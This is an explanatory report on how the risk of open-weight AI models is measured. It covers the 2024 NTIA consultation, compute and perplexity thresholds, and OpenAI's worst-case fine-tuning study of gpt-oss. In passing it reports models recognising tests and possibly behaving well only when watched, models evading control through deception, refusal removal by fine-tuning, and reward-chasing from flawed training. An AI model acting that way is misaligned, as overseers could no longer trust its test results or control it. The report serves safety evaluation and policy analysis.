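# Measuring the risk of open-weight AI models, and how evidence of harm builds up

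## What open-weight models are and what a lasting risk metric would have to do

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, a computer adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well, which is expensive for a large model. Stability AI, in its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), put the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter language model at nearly $5 million, and OpenAI's cost for GPT-4 at $100 million. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only hardware able to run the model.

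Meta, Google, Mistral and Stability AI have released model weights. Other developers keep theirs on their own servers and offer access only through a service they control, so their models are called closed. Many arrangements fall in between, such as licences that forbid certain uses or download pages that screen applicants. For measuring risk, the important distinction is whether copies have left the developer's control.

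A risk metric is a measurable quantity meant to track how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A good one would let a developer or a government judge a model before its weights are released. In February 2024 the US government asked the public whether any such metric for open-weight models would last.

### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can change or withdraw it the same day, but after an open release it can correct only its own copy. People on opposing sides of the debate agree on this. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), from a trade association of about 375 information companies that favours openness, grants that once models are released, an upstream developer cannot "claw them back". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies how humans might lose control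 of advanced AI, called release "an irreversible action". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes opening models in tiers as evidence of safety comes in, starts from the same premise. Websites that host models have some control over their spread. Hugging Face (2024), the most widely used host, has limited the use of models such as GPT4chan, which produced harassing text at an unusual rate. A takedown slows new downloads, but it does not remove copies on private disks or stop users from passing files to one another.

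The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. The operator of a closed service can inspect every query, but a developer that releases its weights gets no record of the queries people run on their own machines. Stability AI acknowledged that upstream developers "may have limited visibility or control over downstream activity". Downloads can still be counted. Stability AI found 78,493 modified versions of 18 popular model families on Hugging Face up to February 2024. Meta's Llama family accounted for 12,132 of them, made by 4,560 outside developers and downloaded about 11.6 million times. These figures show how far models spread, but not how people use them. One download may sit unused while another serves a thousand people, and there is no public record of what users typed in either case.

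Finally, anyone can change the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small, specialised dataset, that adjusts the weights for a new purpose. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and MIRI cited experiments in which people with access to the weights did this at minimal cost. Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, through better prompts or through scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. So the versions that might do harm may not exist yet when testers examine the model before release.

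These properties are also much of the reason people want open weights. Running a model locally keeps confidential data on the user's own machines, and modification lets small organisations build models they could not afford to train from scratch. MIRI itself considered access for outside safety researchers an important argument for opening the models of 2024.

### The question the US government asked

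President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department, through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is a powerful general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reproduces the order's definition of the dual-use kind. Such a model must be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also either be very good already at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy or public health, or be one that could be "easily modified"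 to become so.

The order's examples were models that substantially help non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. SIIA read the words "easily modified" to mean that a model should fall outside the definition if its safeguards were extremely difficult to remove. On that reading, whether a model meets the legal definition depends on a technical measurement of how well its safeguards resist tampering.

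The NTIA published its request for comment in February 2024. Question 8 concerned decisions that would still be useful after the technology had changed. In part (b), the agency asked about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and whether a cutoff such as the order's 10^26 operations would work in the long term. In part (c), it asked more generally whether there were "more robust risk metrics" for open models "that will stand the test of time", and whether it should also look at models outside the order's definition.

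### How commenters answered

Several prominent respondents did not name such a metric. Hugging Face answered part (b) but not part (c). It warned that thresholds on any single variable "will not give robust insight to model capability" and would "adapt with time and incentives", and it judged existing model tests too immature to base governance decisions on. SIIA wanted qualitative thresholds instead of compute thresholds and also did not answer part (c). Qualitative thresholds may well stay useful longer than a limit on the number of operations, but without a stated way of applying them, two assessors could disagree about the same model.

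Two large developers treated the metric as something that still had to be developed. Google (2024) asked what metrics and evaluations "we need to develop" to tell when a model is too risky to release openly and when it is safe enough. It thought the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks, but foresaw a class of models that might call for a presumption against release. Meta (2024) urged the government to standardise threat models and evaluations so that "risk can be measured quantitatively and consistently", with standard thresholds to follow. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, reviewed the comparative risks of open models and otherwise stressed the benefits of openness, but said that particular risks needed more rigorous research (CDT, 2024).

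MIRI gave the bluntest assessment, saying there was "not currently a rigorous way" to weigh the costs and benefits of making weights widely available. It argued that this requires knowing what a model could do at its most dangerous, but testers see only what their own methods bring out, and people will keep inventing better methods after the weights are public. Tests therefore give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and a test that finds no dangerous ability can't rule one out. MIRI did not think the models of 2024 were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted a precedent for later ones, under which developers release weights only when they can be confident of causing no significant harm.

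Another group of respondents doubted that anyone should measure the risk of models at all. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They described a knowledge problem for rules about models, which must rest on guesses because harm comes from a model's uses and nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance. They argued that the kinds of harm that law addresses, such as injury, fraud and discrimination, change more slowly than those uses, and that courts and agencies that act after a harm can gather the facts of each case. They compared this to electricity, where nobody regulates power stations to stop householders from burning down their homes with bad wiring.

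Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, similarly argued that policymakers should address risks iteratively "as they become apparent" and demand solid evidence before they intervene. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing company, saw the consultation as a way to collect information now and decide later whether policy was necessary. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, asked for a focus on "measurable and foreseeable harms" rather than loosely described risks. In all of these proposals, policymakers make rules after evidence has built up from the models' use.

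This position is strong for ordinary harms, because they are frequent, their victims are identifiable and a court can award damages. It is weaker where a single event could be very large, and weaker still where nobody can recall the product. Stout cites Google's response to Gemini's historically inaccurate images in early 2024 as proof that developers have every incentive to fix their mistakes. Google switched the feature off while it worked on a repair, which it could do because Gemini was closed. The developer of an open-weight model with a similar fault can improve the next version, but the faulty one stays in circulation.

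*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), from a consumer advocacy group, questions whether the order's category would last. The category assumed that the dangerous models would be few, very large and costly, but small models were already catching up with large ones and consumer hardware was improving. This combination of features therefore "may not be durable or reliable as a regulatory target". A metric built for one generation of models can keep producing results long after the danger has shifted to models it doesn't cover.

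### The verdict and what became of it

NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 comments by its own count (Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362). The report found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Conclusion* makes clear that this judgement concerned marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to that already posed by closed models and existing technology.

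NTIA's conclusion left developers free to release open-weight models. The agency argued that a ban would limit "the crucial evidence-gathering". It proposed that the government instead monitor the field by collecting evidence and comparing it with indicators and thresholds, then act if the risk grew, if necessary by restricting access to models. NTIA acknowledged that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restrictions might emerge only after models with the relevant capabilities already existed or were already public.

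The plan was a recommendation to a president with less than six months left in office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the NTIA's report did not bind the new administration to build the indicators or set the thresholds. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made encouraging open-weight models an aim of federal policy. It also assigned a Commerce Department centre to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks, so some official collection of evidence continued after the order that had prompted it was revoked.

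### From capability to risk

Much of the disagreement among the commenters comes from using the word "risk" for several different things. Take a model that answers virology questions well. Its *capability* is what it can do in a test, here the share of questions it answers correctly. It becomes a *hazard* when that capability is in a form that could contribute to harm, for instance when the weights are public and somebody has removed the refusals. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts harms, here the number of attempts to misuse the model. *Harm*, in this example, is people falling ill. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

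Several things must happen before a model that scores well on a test can contribute to an outbreak. Somebody must want to cause one, obtain the model and get correct, usable answers from it. NTIA distinguished designing weapons and finding information about them from synthesising, producing, acquiring and using them. The attacker must also get through those practical stages without being caught, and the weapon must then infect people. The model's answers must also have made a difference, which is why Stanford HAI (2024) proposed comparing open models with closed ones and with older tools such as search engines.

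Models with the same virology score could add very different amounts of risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 people a year try to cause an outbreak, that 10% of them reach a workable plan without a model's help, and that 1% of those with a plan complete every later step. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. A model that raises the share with a workable plan to 40% raises the expected number to 0.4. If nobody can complete the later steps, the expected number is zero with or without the model. If the model also helps with the practical work and raises the 1% to 5%, the expected number becomes 2, twenty times the original figure.

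### Five criteria for a metric

The request for comment used the words "robust" and "stand the test of time" without defining either. Five separate requirements make the question answerable:

- Valid: the readings track harm. MIRI was asking about validity when it questioned whether the proxy tasks in safety tests "actually measure the dangerous capabilities of interest". The virology example adds a further gap, between the dangerous capability and the injury.
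- Robust: the metric is hard to game and gives similar readings under reasonable changes of test method. If one more week of fine-tuning turns a safe reading into a dangerous one, the first reading mostly recorded how hard the testers had tried.
- Durable: a given reading still means about the same risk years later. It can come to mean more, because people learn to get better work out of the same weights, or less, because vaccines, software patches and other defences improve.
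- Measurable for a model nobody hosts centrally: somebody outside the developer's company can take the reading without seeing users' queries. Laboratory tests on the weights pass easily. Counts of suspicious requests or banned accounts, which a closed provider can keep, do not.
- Available before release: the reading arrives while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

It is hard for a metric to be both valid and available early. A count of injuries measures harm about as directly as possible, but it comes too late to help with the model that caused them. A laboratory test can be run in time, but its relevance to harm depends on assumptions about every step between the test result and the harm, and any of these may be wrong. Nobody can observe a metric's durability when it is introduced. One can only look at how long earlier metrics stayed useful, and whether the reasons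 they stopped being useful still apply.

### Why a measure that becomes a target gets gamed

Social scientists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. A metric usually works because it correlates with what people care about. Once a good score brings a reward, such as permission to release a model, people look for the easiest way to improve the score, which often leaves the underlying danger unchanged. Under a compute threshold, a developer can train a model using just less compute than the threshold. If the test is a published list of dangerous questions, the developer can teach the model to refuse those questions and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

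Choosing models by their test scores makes them look safer than they are, even if nobody cheats. We can write a model's reading as M = H + e, where H is the true hazard and e is the test's error. A rule that passes only models with low readings will pass some that are safe and some that had a lucky error. If H and e are independent and normally distributed, a model that reads d points below average has a true hazard that is, on average, d × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(e)) points below average. When the two variances are equal, a model that scores ten points safer than average is on average only five points safer. Developers who try many versions of a model and release the one with the best score will produce this effect.

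A model's behaviour can also distort the measurement. In early 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. MIRI cited this case and warned that models that can tell they are being tested may behave differently in use.

If an evaluation made a model look safer than it is, the provider of a closed model can tighten the controls after launch, but a developer that has released open weights cannot recall them. Hugging Face proposed to lower the stakes of evaluation by starting with voluntary reports of which replicable evaluations a developer had run, and by avoiding single hard thresholds. Developers have less reason to game a report that triggers no action, but such a report will not stop a dangerous release.

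## Training compute, model size and perplexity as measures of risk

Lawmakers trying to single out the most powerful AI models have mostly used training compute, which NTIA asked about by name. The measure is attractive because anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with one multiplication.

### Estimating compute from parameters and data

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. To predict a token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb for the total number of operations, C:

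C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

Two of Meta's open-weight models differ greatly in size but took similar amounts of compute to train. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

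In Meta's published results for the chat versions, the small model scored 68.4 against the large model's 52.9 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 62.2 against 25.6 on the programming test HumanEval. Yet the large model had almost nine times as many parameters. Training compute was a much better guide than parameter count, but it still ranked the large model higher, by no more than 17%. Executive Order 14110's definition requires at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would have excluded the better model.

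In the versions without chat training, the larger model was slightly ahead on MMLU, by 69.7 to 66.6. So a good part of the small model's lead between the chat versions came from Meta's final fine-tuning, which adds very little to the compute total.

### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. This requirement, which ended with the order, was the same whether or not a company planned to publish the weights.

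The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any risks found. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model is classed as a systemic risk.

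California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, went back to 10^26. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer that meets only the compute threshold has fairly light duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it must publish a high-level transparency report, while a developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26.

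Neither state exempts open-weight models, but the California law's compute and revenue tests suit them poorly. The law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model. A person who downloads a model and retrains it with little compute into something more dangerous therefore has no duties under the law. Developers who give their models away may also earn too little revenue to face the heavier requirements, however capable their models are.

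### Why a fixed figure ages

Compute measures what goes into training, and the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months.

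If the compute needed for some ability halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(t/h) after t months. With a halving time of eight months, the factor over three years is 2^4.5, or about 23. An ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.4 × 10^24 at the end, less than half the European threshold. The confidence interval for the halving time gives factors from 6 to nearly 150, and Amodei's guess gives 64. These estimates concern pretraining, so gains from later training and from better use of the finished model are additional.

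| Halving time | Fall in required compute over three years | What an ability that first took 10^26 operations would then take |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The executive order's figure of 10^26 operations, now just over three years old, has become a less reliable marker of frontier models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026, cites a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes training done after pretraining, though a commenter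 there pointed out that "most" does not rule out the very strongest models having exceeded the figure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, thought in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26 operations.

Two open-weight models released in 2024 show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported nearly identical MMLU scores for the two models and a clear lead for its own in mathematics.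 The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 405B passes and DeepSeek-V3 does not.

DeepSeek owed part of that lead to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 the company published a clearer example, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If we assume the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 operations, well under a thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

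Legislators noticed that measures of training compute can miss models trained on another model's output. The EU AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have cost a small fraction of that.

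A released model can improve without further training, because users can use more compute when they run it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a user has a 70-billion-parameter model write a hundred attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, this takes 1.4 × 10^17 operations, about one six-millionth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. Models trained to reason at length improve a great deal with this extra compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several jurisdictions assumed greater ability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time. That warning still holds, although progress in 2026 has not supported Caputo's other suggestion, that pretraining might be reaching its limits. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best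 score on its index combining many benchmarks has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Specialised models can fall far below general compute thresholds even when first released. Evo, a DNA model released in 2024 by the Arc Institute and Stanford researchers, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion DNA letters. The rule therefore gives roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is about one eight-thousandth of 10^26 and also below the executive order's separate threshold for biology. In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses of animals and plants from the training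 data. But general-purpose language models trained with a hundred times Evo's compute may not come close to it at designing such genomes. Its successor, Evo 2, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, which would have exceeded the order's biology threshold if the order had still been in force.

A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some ordinary ones. The law firm Orrick, in its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected cheaper computing and continued investment to bring more developers within SB 53's scope over time. A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore end up covering many models whose abilities have become common, while missing a newer, more efficient model that can do something no earlier model could.

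### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds know most of these limitations. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment by legal researchers, conceded that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete, but still supported thresholds because they let a law apply to only a few developers. This works if the models that most need a closer look are usually among those trained with the most compute, whether or not compute itself causes harm.

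California's SB 53 calls for a definition that lets developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. Training compute meets these criteria well, since both the developer planning a run and the owner of the data centre know roughly how many operations the developer will pay for. A dangerous-capability test meets none of them before the model exists.

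But a first filter has to let through only models that need no further examination, because nobody examines the ones it lets through. If most of the models advancing the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, the filter misses many of the models it was meant to catch. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the compliance threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of algorithmic progress, so the lower threshold would have the same problem by early 2029.

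Regular revision is the better answer, and SB 53 partly provides for it. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. The state may also come to rely less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies. Every developer would then get some scrutiny, and compute would determine how much.

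If regulators lower a threshold two years after an open-weight model was released below it, the developer may have to write a report, but the change comes too late to prevent the release of the weights.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the results of pretraining rather than its inputs. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

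Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, and a lower value means better prediction. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

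According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's main evaluation text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

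Perplexity addresses the main fault of compute as a measure, because it reflects better algorithms that lower the loss without adding operations. Pachocki also argued that it covers a broad range of abilities, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do, and can give early warning of new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

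The proposal was about controlling how fast the leading laboratories build stronger models, and nobody put it forward as a test for releasing weights. As Kaplan describes it, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits of this kind on 30 November. A measure that worked for setting that pace would also interest anyone deciding about open release, because both decisions need an early estimate of a model's capability.

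### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 gives the numbers, with ability measured on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
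|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The gap is larger over a longer period, as thezvi observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in the ability index.

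Kaplan's next objection was Goodhart's law. Under a cap, a developer gains by making its model look worse than it is, and it gives up almost nothing by doing this with pretraining loss. It could change how training winds down at the end, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss while reinforcement learning still produced an equally good final model. Customers never see the loss, but to honestly get a low score on a broad ability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product, which customers would notice.

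The last drawback of a cap was that laboratories unable to pretrain stronger models would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller ones. Kaplan thought this could be more dangerous, since a flaw in one of thousands of training exercises can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour decreased as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admitted that this evidence was preliminary. The largest model was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it was being watched. If developers of open-weight models responded to a cap in the same way, there would be another drawback, because small models are the ones that most people can run at home.

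Anthropic's alternative still uses loss as an early warning, but adds measures taken after all training is finished: a broad ability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is more complicated than using a single number, and the ability index stays useful only if someone keeps replacing the benchmarks that models have mastered.

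### Scores on the five criteria

For open-weight models, it matters a good deal whether outsiders can make these measurements themselves. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but the file does not show how many tokens it was trained on, so an outsider's estimate of training compute depends on what the developer discloses. Anyone with the weights can also run the model on a text and calculate its perplexity. But chat training and reinforcement learning distort a model's predictions of ordinary text, so an outsider needs the pretrained version, which developers do not always publish. The text must also be one that the developer could not have trained on.

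Losses are even harder to compare between developers, because two models may divide the same passage into different numbers of tokens. If the passage has a total loss of 990 and one model splits it into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.99. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 900 tokens has a loss per token of 1.10. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this, but the result still depends on the choice of text. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 down to 0.237 for its released models and OpenAI's from 0.99 down to 0.76, but nobody can tell from these figures which company's models predict text better.

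| Criterion | Parameter count | Training compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Poor | Fair for general models of the same period, poor for specialised ones | Fair for pretrained models, poor after reinforcement learning |
| Robust | Poor: changes with the model's design | Fair: hard to misstate by much, easy to stay just below | Poor: changes with the text, the tokens and the end of training |
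| Durable | Poor | Poor: drifts about 23-fold in three years | Poor so far: allows for better pretraining, misses later gains |
| Measurable for a model nobody hosts | Good | Fair: needs the developer's token count | Fair: needs the pretrained weights and unseen text |
| Available before release | Good: known before training | Good: known before training | Good: known after pretraining |

All three measures do best on availability and worst on durability. They also share a validity problem that better measurement would not fix, because each describes a model's general strength. If a developer removed virology from the training data, parameter count, compute and overall perplexity would barely change, but the model would be much less useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

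## Testing how dangerous a model becomes after worst-case fine-tuning

Developers and government institutes also test models directly on hazardous subjects such as virology. These dangerous-capability tests consist of tasks that someone planning serious harm would have to complete, and most published ones cover biology and computer security.

### What the tests ask

Most biology tests use written questions, because nobody can check a model's advice by making a weapon. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on four such tests to examine gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves and test skills that attackers and ordinary laboratory workers would both use.

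| Test | Task | Expert score used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54% (80th percentile of experts) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an experiment failed, using 52 unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that papers rarely record | 80% (the experts' most common answers) |
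| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% |

Security tests come closer to the real activity, because the model can safely attack a computer set up for the test. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, in which the model must carry out many steps in sequence, as an intruder in a company's network would.

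A good score on these tests doesn't show that a novice could carry out an attack with the model's help. Researchers study that question in trials with people.

### Why the shipped model gives only a lower bound

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, removing the refusals and adding practice in biology, it beat the expert score of about 20%. The zero accurately described the released model's behavior but was useless for estimating what a determined user could get out of it.

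The danger of an open release depends on the highest test score the model could reach after any modification somebody could make. Testing the shipped model gives a score that can't be higher than that maximum and may be far below it. Testers who try twenty modifications get closer, but they still report only the best of the twenty. The set of possible modifications also keeps growing after release as people invent new methods, which was MIRI's objection in 2024.

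OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI focused on the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, using the reinforcement-learning system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. Part of the training removed the model's refusals. The rest tried to make it as capable as possible in either biology, where it learned to answer questions with a web browser, or security,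 where it practised on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 was therefore meant to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, and the comparison with the open-weight models was meant to show whether releasing it would add new risk.

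In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other three tests. It remained below expert level at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had written extra training material for that skill. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training.

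The fine-tuning improved the model's security performance very little. Scores on professional-level CTFs rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints, although the researchers rated four of them as easy. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned approaches that were working, which had little to do with security knowledge.

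An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of exercises solved within k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that keep failing for the same reason. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed before making that many.

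OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability open-weight models already offered, but would not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version of the paper presented at a conference the following year, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the "net new harm" from the release as limited. The tests are much stronger evidence about capability than about harm, because they did not measure how many people would try to misuse the model or whether they would succeed.

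### How much the study could establish

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations under a nondisclosure agreement, with instructions to propose only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days (METR, 2025). OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted and a request for clear criteria for "High" as only partly met.

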